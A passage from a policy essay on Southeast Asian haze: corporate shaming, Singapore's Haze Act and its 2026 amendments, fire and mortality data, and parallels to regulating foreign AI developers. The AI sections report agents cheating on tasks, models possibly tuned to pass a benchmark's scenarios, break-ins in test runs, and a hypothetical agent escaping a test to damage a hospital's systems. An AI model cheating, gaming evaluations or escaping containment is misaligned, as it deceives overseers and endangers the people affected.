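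But Yudhoyono made the same concession in 2013, and two years later Indonesian officials were again telling neighbouring countries to be grateful. Public pressure has repeatedly got Indonesia to apologise, ratify and promise, which a president or parliament can do in a day. Keeping peat wet and inspecting land concessions takes provincial officials years, and most of that work happens when the air is clear and no foreign minister is complaining.

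### The paper boycott of 2015

Companies ought to be easier to shame because they need customers. The best test is Asia Pulp & Paper (APP), one of the world's largest paper companies. Chin (2026), in *Asia Pulp & Paper, tied to haze-linked suppliers, given temporary restrictions*, describes what happened to it in Singapore in 2015:

1. The National Environment Agency listed APP among the firms it was investigating over the haze.
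2. The Singapore Environment Council, a non-profit organisation that runs the country's green label, suspended the label on APP's products.
3. Supermarkets took the products off their shelves, including the Paseo brand of tissues.

All three conditions held. A public agency made the accusation, although it was still a suspicion. Shoppers could recognise Paseo, and the supermarkets could stop sales immediately, without waiting for a court.

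The boycott, or at least the scandal around it, led to a stricter label. The old label had required companies to show only that they used sustainable sources and manufacturing processes. From 2017, certified pulp and paper companies had to pledge zero burning on their plantations, manage peat better, and invest in detecting and fighting fires. APP qualified for the new label in May 2019.

In October 2026 Singapore sent notices about fires to four of APP's suppliers. Three of them, Bumi Andalas Permai, Bumi Mekar Hijau and SBA Wood Industries, had received similar notices in 2015, and those cases were still open. The label had changed what APP promised, but it evidently had not kept fire off the land of APP's suppliers. The suppliers may still have become more careful, since fires can spread from outside and there might have been more of them without the label, but nobody has shown that they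 did.

The boycott also had limited reach because Singapore has only about six million people and APP sells paper around the world. The company could withstand losing some shelf space there for a while. Once it had formally met the new standard, it could sell its products with a better label than before.

The council was gentler in 2026. It required APP to report daily on its response to the fires, and warned that it might suspend the label if the reports were unsatisfactory. APP stressed that the restrictions were not a suspension, according to CNA's *Indonesian firm APP says green label restrictions are not a suspension* (2026). This may be a better use of the label than suspending it, because the council can keep demanding information from a company that still has the label to lose.

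### The companies named in 2026

Singapore named many more companies in 2026. The environment agency sent notices to seven Indonesian firms on 16 October and to three more on 19 October, asking how they were preventing and putting out fires. Firms faced no penalty for ignoring these notices (Hamzah and Begum (2026), in *NEA issues legal notices under haze law to 10 Singapore-based companies*), so the immediate pressure came mainly from publicity. On 23 October the agency demanded information, with penalties for ignoring the demand, from ten Singapore-based companies that had concessions in Indonesia or links to companies that did. They included two APP companies and the palm oil producers Wilmar, First Resources and Bumitama Agri. By the next day three of the ten had promised to cooperate (Hamzah and Ang (2026), in *3 S’pore firms to cooperate with authorities after getting haze law notices*).

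Most of these firms sell palm oil, which is harder to boycott than tissues because it goes into biscuits, soap and cooking oil under other companies' brands. Much of Indonesia's palm oil is also sold in India and China, which the haze does not reach. Most shoppers interviewed for *受烟霾影响深感环保重要 多数受访消费者拒买涉事公司产品* (2026), an article in the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, said they would refuse pulp and paper products from companies whose suppliers were linked to burning, and did not mind paying more. What shoppers tell reporters is weak evidence of what they buy once the haze clears. Experts quoted in Chin's *Consumers can put pressure on haze-linked firms by buying green-labelled products* (2026) thought that retailers and the government would have to act too. Certification gives some assurance but does not guarantee that a product has caused no harm, according to experts in CNA's *Could everyday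 products be linked to haze?* (2026).

Singapore therefore also targeted investors and lenders. Its stock exchange questioned seven listed palm oil firms. Shanmugam warned that banks would have to consider the legal and environmental risks of lending to companies linked to the fires, and that the government would check whether such companies were receiving grants (Hamzah and Yusof, 2026, *S’pore to use ‘every legal and regulatory lever’ against companies*). In *Beyond profits, oil palm investors in S’pore must demand accountability over haze*, Kang (2026) urged shareholders to press the companies too.

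The market's first reaction was small. On 26 October, the first trading day after the second round of notices, shares in First Resources fell 4.9 per cent and Bumitama's fell 6.7 per cent, but both recovered from their lows that day, according to EconoTimes' *First Resources, Bumitama Agri Shares Recover After Haze Notices* (2026). Investors may also have worried about fines rather than reputation. If banks charged these companies more for loans, the pressure would be stronger and last longer, but there is no sign yet that any bank has done so.

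The accusations were also open to dispute. First Resources said that some of the fires had started outside its boundaries and had become too large and fast to contain. Shanmugam replied that such statements were "not good enough", however well drafted. His reply may be good politics, but the company's explanation could be true, and the maps alone are not enough to check it. AsiaOne's *'You know the Singapore Govt. We will do what is right'* (2026) reports that ministers met leaders of companies in industries linked to the haze on 28 October. Shanmugam was more careful that day, and did not want to give the impression that Singapore-registered companies were the main or only cause (AsiaOne, *'Govt taking this matter seriously and is determined to act'*, 2026). Singapore needed that restraint, because if it names a company that the evidence later clears, other companies will find its next list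 easier to dismiss.

### Ratings and accusations of AI developers

AI developers are much easier to identify than plantation owners, because there are only a few at the frontier and their products carry their names. Many customers could also switch to a competitor within a day. But making a credible accusation is difficult, because outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a company.

One approach is to grade companies on their practices. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to do this for its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of very powerful AI. Such grades depend heavily on what companies publish and on the panel's judgement. When every company does badly, customers have little reason to switch.

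Testing the models themselves is more objective. In early December 2026 Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

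The tracker meets the three conditions better than any list of plantation companies. Gray Swan runs the same scenarios on every model, so one company can't blame another for its results. Each result belongs to a particular product. The audience includes businesses deciding which agent to trust with their work, and they lose money if the agent fakes its results. It is also better to name the model than the company, because a single score for Google would hide the very large difference between its two figures.

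It is too early to know whether the tracker will change what developers do. They may train their models to behave well only in Gray Swan's scenarios, much as a company can meet a label's requirements without preventing fires. Gray Swan could reduce this risk by changing its scenarios regularly and keeping some secret. Such a tracker also covers only models that outsiders can use, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened in developers' internal tests.

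A different kind of shaming came on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. TNW's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* lists signatories ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

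The timing was good, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and needed investors' confidence. But "not a safe AI company" is a judgment, and people who disagree about whether AI should speed up or slow down probably mean different things by it. The charge about the dropped commitments is stronger because anyone can compare the old policy with the new one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for laws that would bind all frontier labs, most recently in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). That reasonably answers the charge of racing, since a company that slowed down alone might only lose its place to a less careful one, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic made the promise.

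Critics could accuse Anthropic of going back on its offer to pause only because it had made one. If critics mostly attack broken promises, companies may learn to promise less, so critics also need to press developers that have promised nothing.

### Whether shaming makes companies secretive

The main objection to shaming is that it punishes honesty. Anthropic searched its own test runs and published the three break-ins it found. If this leads to headlines about dangerous Claude models, while a competitor that never looked gets no bad press, the competitor has made the better business decision. A plantation manager who is shamed for reporting a small fire early is likewise worse off than one who stays silent. Some governments therefore want incident reports to stay confidential.

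This objection is strong against shaming that relies on company disclosures, but much weaker against Gray Swan's tests or satellite images, which work whether or not the company is candid. Critics can also focus on concealment rather than the incident itself. OpenAI reportedly kept quiet for weeks about its agents on the German programmers' site, and it would have been fair to criticise that delay more harshly than the original mistake. Ratings can reward disclosure directly, as the *AI Safety Index* does by giving marks for sharing information.

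A common suggestion for ASEAN is that affected states name companies rather than governments. Singapore did roughly this in 2026. The approach suits non-interference well because a state can say that a company let its land burn without judging Indonesia's government. It should suit AI too, since a Southeast Asian government could publish the results of its own tests on American and Chinese models without commenting on how either country regulates its developers.

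The separation between companies and governments is never complete, however. Malaysia defended its plantation firms much as Indonesia defended itself, and the United States or China might defend AI developers they consider strategically important. Naming only companies also leaves the source state with little of the blame. The three paper suppliers were still operating concessions in South Sumatra eleven years after Singapore first sent them notices, and only Indonesia could have revoked those concessions.

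## National laws that reach companies abroad

Publicity can drive away a company's customers, but it can't force the company to hand over documents or pay a fine. A national law can do so if the company is within its reach, and a parliament can pass one without consensus in ASEAN. Singapore's parliament passed the Haze Act on 5 August 2014, and it came into force on 25 September, according to Singapore Statutes Online's *Transboundary Haze Pollution Act 2014* (2014).

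Vivian Balakrishnan, then environment minister, told parliament that the countries with the fires already had laws against burning but did not enforce them enough. In the speech, published by the Ministry of Sustainability and the Environment (2014), he presented the bill as a complement to those countries' enforcement. He based its reach on the "objective territorial principle" of international law, under which a state may punish conduct that starts abroad and takes effect at home, as in the textbook example of a shot fired across a border.

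The Haze Act imposes no obligations on Indonesia's government, so it formally complies with non-interference. But a Singapore court that tries a case under it has to decide what happened on Indonesian land and who controlled that land.

### The offence

Section 5 of Singapore's *Transboundary Haze Pollution Act, 2014* makes it an offence for a company, partnership or any similar body to engage in conduct anywhere in the world that causes or contributes to haze pollution in Singapore. The body needs no connection to Singapore. It also commits an offence if it condones such conduct by someone else, which includes failing to stop a fire that another person has lit.

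A parent company is liable if it participates in managing a landholder that causes or condones the haze. To participate, the parent must take an actual part in the landholder's affairs, control the decision that led to the burning, or run the business as a manager would; owning shares is not enough. Directors and other officers are also personally guilty unless they prove that they did not consent and took proper care to prevent the offence.

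Under the Act, haze counts as "haze pollution" only if Singapore's Pollutant Standards Index stays at or above 101, the bottom of the unhealthy range, for at least 24 hours. In February 2026 the index peaked at 69, and Singapore's Ministry of Sustainability and the Environment told parliament that the haze did not warrant an investigation under the Act.

### One fire, from smoke to landholder

Suppose again that a fire burns in a concession in Riau. Smoke from hundreds of fires mixes on the way to Singapore, and probably nobody saw who lit this one. Balakrishnan admitted that any evidence would be "circumstantial at best". Section 8 therefore sets out presumptions, which a court must accept until the accused proves the contrary:

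1. **From smoke to fire.** Prosecutors prove that Singapore had haze, that the Riau land was burning at about that time, and that satellite and weather data showed its smoke moving towards Singapore. The court then presumes that smoke from this fire was part of the haze, even if other fires were burning.
2. **From land to company.** A map shows the land as the company's concession. The court presumes that the company owns or occupies it.
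3. **From company to conduct.** The court presumes that the company caused or contributed to the haze, or condoned someone else's doing so.
4. **From company to parent.** If prosecutors prove that a Singapore firm participates in the company's management, the court presumes the same of that firm.

This chain of presumptions is powerful because in most criminal trials the prosecution would have to prove each link. But it depends on a map from a foreign government or one of its agencies, from someone who received a formal demand for information under section 10, or from a person whom Singapore has approved for the purpose. A map that an environmental group drew from satellite images triggers no presumption unless Singapore has approved the group as a source. Indonesia's refusal to share concession maps therefore removed one of the easiest ways to make the case.

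The company still has a complete defence if a war or an exceptional, unavoidable natural disaster was the only cause of the haze. A dry El Niño year would not qualify if people lit the fires. The company also has a defence if it proves that another person caused the haze without its knowledge or against its wishes. That person can't be an employee, a contractor (such as a crew hired to clear the land) or a local landowner with whom the company has a farming arrangement.

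If a stranger lit the fire and the company let it burn, prosecutors could charge the company with condoning it. The company would then have to prove that it took all reasonable measures to prevent and stop the fire. First Resources' explanation for its fires would have to meet that standard.

The maximum fine in 2014 was S$100,000 for each day of haze. A company that had also ignored a notice to fight the fire could be fined another S$50,000 a day, but the total could not exceed S$2 million. People in Singapore can separately sue for illness, damaged property or lost profits, and the Act does not cap those claims.

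A claimant who wins such a case might not collect any money. Indonesian courts generally do not enforce foreign judgments, so the claimant would need to find assets that the company keeps in Singapore or in another country whose courts would enforce the judgment. *Extra-territorial liability and enforcement* (Chong and Schacherer, 2025) examines the difficulties of jurisdiction, choice of law and enforcement under the Act.

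### Twelve years without a conviction

Singapore has used its haze law against companies in only two haze episodes, in 2015 and 2026, according to *S’pore aims to tighten haze law amid hurdles in gathering evidence* (Ang, 2026). It has not sued or fined anyone over the 2015 fires, but four cases from that year are still open, including the three against APP's suppliers.

The 2015 investigation led to one serious confrontation between Singapore and Indonesia. In May 2016 Singapore's environment agency obtained a court warrant against a director of an Indonesian company who had failed to attend an interview while in Singapore, and Indonesia protested. The warrant had no force outside Singapore, so the director could avoid it by staying away.

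Ang reports that all ten Singapore-registered firms that received demands for information in October 2026 had acknowledged them by 26 October. But no company had been prosecuted under the Act by 30 October, according to CNA's *The challenges facing Singapore’s haze law* (2026), so Singapore has convicted nobody under it in more than twelve years.

Balakrishnan warned in 2014 not to expect many prosecutions, but none is a poor result for a law with such generous presumptions. Grace Fu, the current environment minister, blamed two obstacles. Foreign companies can refuse to cooperate if none of their officers enter Singapore. And the evidence about who controls the land, how companies are connected and what they did to prevent fires is often abroad, where Singapore's investigators can't collect or check it.

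The Act's rules made both obstacles worse. If a foreign company had no office in Singapore and had not agreed to another method, the agency could demand information from it only by handing a notice to one of the company's officers while that officer was in Singapore. A company that ignored the notice risked a fine of up to S$5,000, which was often less than it risked by handing over documents that might help convict it of an offence with a S$2 million fine.

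Malaysia expected the same trouble. *Malaysia drops plans for proposed transboundary haze pollution bill*, by Azhar and Ananthalakshmi, reports that in November 2023 the environment ministry told parliament it would not proceed with a similar bill because it would be hard to get the information for prosecutions. The ministry preferred negotiation but did not entirely abandon the idea of a law. The Star's *Committee to be formed to study transboundary haze issues, says Environment Ministry* (2023) describes plans for a committee whose work would include drafting one. Three years later Malaysia was still relying on diplomacy.

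### The amendments of November 2026

Singapore's parliament tightened the Haze Act on 4 November 2026. It used an urgent procedure to debate and pass the bill in one sitting, and 24 members spoke over six hours (Lim, 2026, *Singapore haze law beefed up with wider enforcement powers*). The vote was unanimous (CNA, 2026, *Enhanced haze law 'not a silver bullet', international cooperation remains crucial*). Fu argued that Singapore might lose evidence in the current investigations if it waited.

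| | Under the 2014 Act | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for causing haze | Up to S$100,000 a day and S$2 million in total | Up to S$1 million a day and S$20 million in total |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to S$10 million |
| When a company can be liable | After 24 hours of unhealthy air in Singapore | As soon as a fire poses a risk of haze in Singapore |
| Reaching a foreign company | Usually by hand, to an officer in Singapore | Also by email, on the agency's website or through the media |
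| Investigation | Relies mainly on what companies provide | Companies must appoint and pay independent assessors on demand |
| Limits on business | None | Orders against firms that the minister designates |

These figures come from *Singapore's stronger haze law could make non-compliant companies 'corporate pariahs'* (Begum, 2026) and *Singapore to raise maximum haze pollution fine tenfold* (Xinhua, 2026). Courts can also add a penalty based on what a company gained, or the losses it avoided, by breaking the law. This matters because clearing land by fire is cheap, and a large plantation group might treat even S$20 million as a business expense.

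The rule on assessors may matter more than the larger fine. The agency's director-general can order a suspected company to hire a private-sector assessor of the director-general's choosing. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to S$20 million (Hamzah and Begum, 2026, *Errant firms face $20m fine, blocked financial services under proposed changes*). The fine for concealment can now be as large as the fine for causing the haze. An assessor still has no right to enter an Indonesian plantation, but a parent company in Singapore can usually give access to its subsidiary's books.

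The 2014 Act already let the agency act before smoke reached Singapore, by sending a preventive notice. But a company committed no offence until Singapore's air had been unhealthy for a day, so it could ignore the notice and hope the wind changed. Hazlina Abdul Halim, an MP, asked the government to define how much risk makes a company liable (CNA, *Hazlina Abdul Halim on Transboundary Haze Pollution (Amendment) Bill*, 2026). This is a fair request because almost any dry-season fire in Sumatra poses some risk to Singapore.

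The most severe new power lets the environment minister designate a company that has been convicted or merely suspected of an offence, has ignored a notice or has received a bad assessment. The government can then restrict other firms' dealings with the company and stop them from supplying it with goods or services, including banking. Firms linked to a designated company, such as retailers that sell its paper, may have to show that their supply chains are clean. Simon Tay, whose 2002 study described ASEAN's first haze plans, told Begum that the threat of designation matters more than any fine.

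Eco-Business' *Will Singapore's tougher haze law follow the money?* points out that the government can designate a company, cutting it off from banks and insurers, without convicting it. This avoids the evidence problem that has stopped every case since 2015, but only by acting on less evidence. An innocent company could lose access to its bank while it waits to clear its name. Lee Hong Chuang, an MP, also worried about blameless businesses that trade with a designated company (CNA, *Lee Hong Chuang on Transboundary Haze Pollution (Amendment) Bill*, 2026). Singapore would do better to reserve designation for companies that refuse to answer, because a refusal is easy to prove and the company can end its punishment by cooperating.

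Eco-Business reports in *Singapore eyes tenfold haze fines, supplier and bank curbs* that the new measures can apply to the 2026 fires. Singapore's constitution forbids punishing an offence more heavily than the law allowed when it was committed, so the assessors and designation are more likely than the S$20 million fine to affect the firms now under investigation.

### Whether the task force turns pressure into cooperation

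Even with these powers, Singapore needs evidence from Indonesia. On 27 October 2026, four days after the agency demanded information from the Singapore-registered companies, the two countries' foreign ministers agreed to set up a Joint Task Force on Strengthening Business Responsibilities. Balakrishnan, who had introduced the Haze Act twelve years earlier, negotiated it for Singapore. The task force is to coordinate information sharing, financial intelligence, cross-border evidence gathering and, where possible, asset recovery, according to Xinhua's *Indonesia, Singapore agree to form task force to tackle haze-linked wildfire firms* (2026).

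Earlier in 2026, the two governments had signed a memorandum on the environment that covered transboundary pollution, according to the Ministry of Sustainability and the Environment's *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Haze Prevention Efforts* (2026). A better reason to expect something from the task force is that each side has what the other lacks. Indonesia has the land licences, the police files and access to the burnt ground, while Singapore has company registers and banks. ABC News' *Singapore and Indonesia set up a task force to combat haze* (2026) reports that Indonesia's foreign minister, Arrmanatha Nasir, welcomed Singapore's offer of data on companies linked to the fires and spoke of following the money. He also announced that hundreds of people and more than 50 companies faced legal proceedings in Indonesia.

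In 2013, by contrast, Singapore mostly wanted maps from Indonesia and had less to give in return. The 2016 warrant was also more provocative than the 2026 notices, half of which went to companies registered in Singapore. Indonesia can help Singapore more easily when Singapore is investigating Singaporean companies.

So far the task force is mostly a promise. Arshad (2026) reports in *Indonesian ministers map out scope of joint task force with Singapore* that the ministers met on 3 November to discuss its scope and working arrangements. Singapore made a specific offer of company data, but Indonesia made no equally specific public offer of concession maps or police files. An official map would be particularly useful to Singapore because it would trigger the Haze Act's presumption about who holds the land. If Indonesia hands one over for use in court, the task force will have achieved more than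 the 2013 agreement on maps did.

RSIS (2015) argued that once Singapore began a prosecution, the haze treaty would oblige the other government to share relevant information and to act against the burning under its own laws. Singapore has never begun a prosecution, so this argument is untested. Even if it is right, the treaty's loose wording would give Indonesia wide discretion to decide what information was relevant.

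At the ASEAN summit on 15 November, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, called for a regional platform where governments would share information about companies behind the fires. He suggested expanding the task force to the whole region (Tham, 2026, *Regional platform to tackle haze among ways for ASEAN to manage differences*). Wong was careful not to single out Indonesia, and said fires could happen in any ASEAN country.

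A platform could catch companies that a two-country task force would miss, such as a Malaysian-owned plantation in Kalimantan. Wong also mentioned the haze centre as an existing mechanism, but the centre deals with fires and emergency help. The platform would need new rules on which company records governments may exchange and use in court. It would also need the consent of governments that have defended their own plantation firms.

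Singapore's law probably helped create the task force, since it gave Indonesia a reason to influence what Singapore did next. But the law wasn't the only cause, because Indonesia also had its worst fires in years and a president who had ordered action against companies. The two governments have agreed to cooperate, but the Haze Act remains unilateral until they start sharing evidence.

### What an affected state can do about a foreign AI developer

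The Haze Act applies when harm reaches Singapore, whereas most AI laws with foreign reach apply when a product enters the country that passed them. The European Union's AI Act covers companies anywhere that put an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. It also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use what their systems produce. A foreign developer of a general-purpose model must appoint a representative in the EU, which gives European regulators someone to contact. Singapore had no such contact for many Indonesian plantation companies.

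The European Commission can demand documents from these developers, test their models and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A percentage works better than Singapore's fixed ceiling when companies vary widely in size.

The AI Act, a market-access law, largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during developers' own tests. A law modelled on the Haze Act could close this gap by covering, for example, an agent that escaped a test in California and damaged a hospital's computers in Jakarta, even if the developer had never sold anything in Indonesia. It could presume that the developer was responsible unless it proved that it had taken all reasonable measures to contain the agent. Prosecutors would still have to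 show whose agent it was, without the physical location that helps to trace a fire.

Blocking a service is quicker and needs no evidence from abroad. The three Southeast Asian governments that blocked Grok in January 2026 restored access within about three weeks, after X promised safeguards. The blocks may have helped secure that promise, but regulators in Britain, the EU and California were also investigating, and xAI had more to lose there. Users can also easily evade a block with a virtual private network. Blocking works best when a government wants one product changed and can describe the change clearly.

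A government can also act against a developer's local office. OpenAI has one in Singapore, and local staff can receive legal papers and answer questions. Singapore has already made American companies comply with its laws. In November 2025 its police ordered Apple and Google to stop people from posing as government agencies in their messaging services, and both agreed. But that was an easy change to a local service. A sales office can't retrain a model, and it may have no access to the records of a test that went wrong in San Francisco. If the government asked for too much, the company could close the office and keep selling online.

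### Why plantation firms are easier to pressure

Singapore has unusual power over the palm oil and paper industries. Several of the largest groups have their headquarters there or are listed on its stock exchange, and many borrow from its banks. Their directors live in Singapore or pass through it. A company shut out of Singapore would have trouble running its plantations in Indonesia, even if no Singaporean bought its products.

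Frontier AI developers depend on Singapore much less. They raise most of their money in the United States or China, keep their senior staff there, and earn only a small part of their revenue in any one Southeast Asian country. If Singapore ordered its banks to stop serving an American developer, the developer could use other banks. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, has invested in Anthropic, but a minority investor can't tell the company how to test its models.

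Blocking a leading AI model would also hurt Singapore more than restricting a paper supplier does. Shops can buy tissues from another supplier, but Singapore's programmers, banks and hospitals would lose a tool that competitors abroad still had. Knowing this, the developer might doubt that the government would keep the block in place for long. The developer's home government might also retaliate. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules it considers unfair to American companies.

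Medium-sized markets face a similar problem. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, much as the EU's does. But its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly 20,000 US dollars, which is negligible for any frontier developer.

Southeast Asian governments have more leverage where a developer needs something local. Malaysia's state of Johor, next to Singapore, has become a major location for data centres, and a government that licenses such a site can require the operator to keep records or answer questions after an incident. ASEAN's members could also agree on the same few conditions for selling AI services. A developer that might abandon one small market would find it harder to give up a region of almost 700 million people. Each government could apply the conditions under its own law, so ASEAN would not need an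 enforcement body. However, a member that wanted to attract a developer's investment would be tempted to leave the conditions out.

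## Whether the haze regime reduced the haze

Southeast Asian governments have adopted two action plans, a treaty and two roadmaps against haze since 1995, and in 2026 they had one of the worst haze seasons in decades. That is discouraging, but the fires might have been even larger without the regime. Burning in Indonesia varies so much with rainfall that one year's haze, whether heavy or light, is weak evidence of whether a policy works.

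### Seven haze episodes

Two ocean patterns bring drought to Indonesia. During an El Niño, the central and eastern Pacific warms, the trade winds weaken and rain moves away from Indonesia. During a positive Indian Ocean Dipole, the western Indian Ocean is warmer than the water off Sumatra, with a similar effect. The worst fire years usually have both.

The pollution figures below are peaks of Singapore's 24-hour Pollutant Standards Index unless otherwise noted in the table. A reading above 100 is unhealthy, and one above 300 is hazardous. A dash means there is no comparable estimate.

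| Episode | Drought conditions | Hectares burned in Indonesia | Air pollution | Deaths | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–98 | Very strong El Niño | About 8 million | 226 | 13,200 to 296,000 | US$4.5 to 19.7 billion |
| 2006 | El Niño and positive dipole | – | 150 | Less than half the 2015 toll | US$11 billion in damage to land alone |
| June 2013 | Short dry spell in a wet year | 163,000 | 246 | – | – |
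| 2015 | Strong El Niño and positive dipole | 2.6 million | Above 300; above 1,500 in Central Kalimantan | 11,880 to 100,300 | US$16.1 to 28 billion |
| 2019 | Weak El Niño, very strong dipole | 1.65 million | Above 100 | More than 1,000 around one Indonesian city | US$5.2 billion |
| 2023 | Strong El Niño and positive dipole | 1.16 million | Above 100 | – | – |
| 2026 | Very strong El Niño | 2.88 million by the end of October | Above 100 on 15 days in a row | 600 to 1,700 in Malaysia | S$2.32 billion in Singapore |

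The burned areas come from different instruments, so small differences between years mean little. The 1997–98 figure is from Kiely, Spracklen and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing costs of Indonesian fires and the benefits of restoring peatland*. The figures for 2015, 2019 and 2023 are official totals, and the 2026 figure is from the mapping project Nusantara Atlas.

Burned area is also a poor guide to haze. *Knowledge systems approaches for enhancing project impacts in complex settings* reports that fires on peat release three to six times as much particulate matter as fires on other soils. *Major atmospheric emissions from peat fires in Southeast Asia during non-drought years* reports that the fires of June 2013 lasted about a week and affected a small part of central Sumatra, but that 84 per cent of the burned land was peat. Those fires caused a higher peak in Singapore's haze than the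 fires of 1997, which burned a far larger area.

The cost estimates cover different losses. The World Bank's estimate of 16.1 billion dollars for 2015 leaves out the long-term effects of smoke on health. Kiely and colleagues included these effects and estimated 28 billion, of which 11.3 billion was the value they assigned to carbon dioxide emissions. The World Bank's estimate of 5.2 billion for 2019 is therefore comparable with the 16.1 billion but not with the 28 billion.

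### Whether 2026 was the worst year on record

In October 2026 the Associated Press called that year's fires the worst on record. *Indonesia faces worst wildfire season in a decade* (Sangomla, 2026) was more cautious, and others called the fires the worst since 2015. These descriptions differ mainly because some records go back further than others.

Nusantara Atlas estimated that 895,650 hectares had burned in Indonesia by August (AsiaOne, *Indonesia's burned land doubles in September as fires rage, data shows*, 2026). By the end of September the total was about 1.9 million hectares, 38 per cent more than at the same point in 2019 (New Vision, *Indonesia fires have burned 'nearly two million hectares'*, 2026). A month later it had reached 2.88 million hectares, more than in all of 2019, previously the worst year in Nusantara Atlas's data (The Straits Times, *Indonesia fires burned through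 nearly 2.9 million ha*, 2026).

The satellites that Nusantara Atlas uses were not available in 2015, so its record leaves out both 2015 and 1997. Its founder, David Gaveau, suspects that 2026 was about as bad as 2015. The fires of 1997–98 burned almost three times as much land as those of 2026. It is therefore safer to call 2026 the "worst since 2015" than the "worst on record", which is true only of a short record.

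The 2026 total is probably too low. Nusantara Atlas leaves out burn scars smaller than 6.25 hectares, and smoke hid some of the land. Indonesia's government had published no total since announcing that 202,000 hectares had burned by the end of July.

Whether Singapore's haze was worse in 2026 than in 2015 depends on the measure. By 19 October 2026 the city had had 15 unhealthy days in a row, compared with a longest run of eight in 2015. But it had fewer hazy days overall, and its average pollution index was lower. Two economists, Euston Quah and Eugene Or, still estimated that the haze up to 31 October cost about 4 per cent more than in 2015 after inflation, according to The Straits Times' *Haze in 2026 estimated to cost Singapore $2.32 billion* (2026). Singapore now has more people, higher incomes and more visitor spending than in 2015, so the same amount of haze does more economic damage.

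### How many people the 2015 haze killed

*Assessing the health impacts of peatland fires* notes that Indonesia's government counted 19 deaths and more than 500,000 acute respiratory infections from the 2015 haze. Koplitz, Mickley and colleagues (2016) estimated 100,300 deaths from the same haze in *Public health impacts of the severe haze in Equatorial Asia*.

An official count includes only deaths that somebody attributed to the smoke. Fine particles also kill people through heart disease and other common illnesses, and a doctor who treats a heart attack in October can't tell whether the patient would have had it in clean air. Researchers therefore estimate the extra deaths across the whole population:

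1. They use satellite data to estimate how much smoke the fires gave off.
2. A computer model of winds and chemistry gives the extra particles that people breathed in each place.
3. A formula based on studies of other populations converts those particles into a percentage increase in deaths.
4. The researchers apply that percentage to the number of people who would normally have died.

Most of the disagreement comes from the third step. Koplitz and colleagues assumed that each extra microgram of fine particles per cubic metre, averaged over a year, raises adult deaths that year by 1 per cent. If smoke adds 60 micrograms from July to October, the twelve-month average rises by 20 micrograms and deaths rise by 20 per cent. In a district where 5,000 adults normally die each year, the method gives 1,000 extra deaths.

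Crippa, Castruccio and colleagues (2016), in *Population exposure to hazardous air quality due to the 2015 fires*, instead used a formula for short-term exposure, in which each extra microgram on a given day raises that day's deaths by about 0.1 per cent. That is a tenth of the other study's rate. They estimated 11,880 deaths (range 6,153 to 17,270), roughly a tenth of the other study's 100,300. They also calculated that about 75,600 people would die each year if such air were breathed every year. The two studies therefore differ much less over how much smoke there was than over how many deaths two months of it causes.

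Neither formula for estimating deaths suits the 2015 haze well. The long-term formula is based on studies of people who breathed polluted air for years. The short-term formula misses deaths that come much later, and it is based mostly on European and American studies of much cleaner air. *The health impacts of Indonesian peatland fires* (Hein, Spadaro and colleagues, 2022) reports that 24-hour averages in Central Kalimantan sometimes exceeded 2,000 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with the World Health Organization's guideline of 15.

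Kiely and colleagues' estimate fell in between, at 55,819 deaths. Hein and colleagues estimated that peat fires in Sumatra and Kalimantan killed about 33,100 adults and 2,900 infants there in an average year between 2013 and 2017. Changing only the formula moved the adult figure from 19,900 to 64,800. A toll of 19 for 2015 is implausible, and the true number is plausibly in the tens of thousands.

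Malaysia rejected the estimate of 100,300 deaths from the 2015 haze because it had found no increase in acute respiratory illness, according to AsiaNews' *US researchers report 100,000 haze-related deaths due to fires in Indonesia* (2016). The objection is weak because the estimate covers deaths from all causes. Malaysia's share was also small. Unearthed's *Haze from Indonesia forest fires caused 100,000 deaths in 2015* (2016) gives 91,600 deaths in Indonesia, 6,500 in Malaysia and 2,200 in Singapore.

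AsiaOne's *Malaysia’s latest haze cost $2.5b in welfare losses* (2026) describes an estimate that the Federation of Malaysian Manufacturers commissioned for 2026. The estimate attributes about 1,700 deaths in Malaysia to fire smoke between 1 July and 22 October, including 1,600 from fires abroad. If the smoke is no more toxic than other fine particles, the toll falls to about 600. The estimate covers only short-term exposure, so comparing it with the figure of 6,500 for 2015 does not show that the haze killed fewer Malaysians in 2026.

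### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Indonesia joined the haze treaty in early 2015 and had its worst fires since 1997 later that year. From 2020 to 2022 it had very few fires, and no month's burned area reached 200,000 hectares. Rainfall explains both the severe fires in 2015 and the few fires in 2021 better than the treaty does, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. *Nationwide monthly burned area monitoring in Indonesia using Sentinel-2* found that the large fire seasons of 2019 and 2023 coincided with El Niño and a positive Indian Ocean Dipole, and that the quiet years coincided with neither.

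The timing of the policies makes it even harder to tell whether they worked. Governments adopted their first plan after the 1994 haze and their second after the 1997 haze. Singapore passed the Haze Act after the 2013 haze, and Indonesia set up a peatland agency after the 2015 haze. Because wetter years usually follow an extreme drought, almost any measure a government adopts after severe haze will appear to work.

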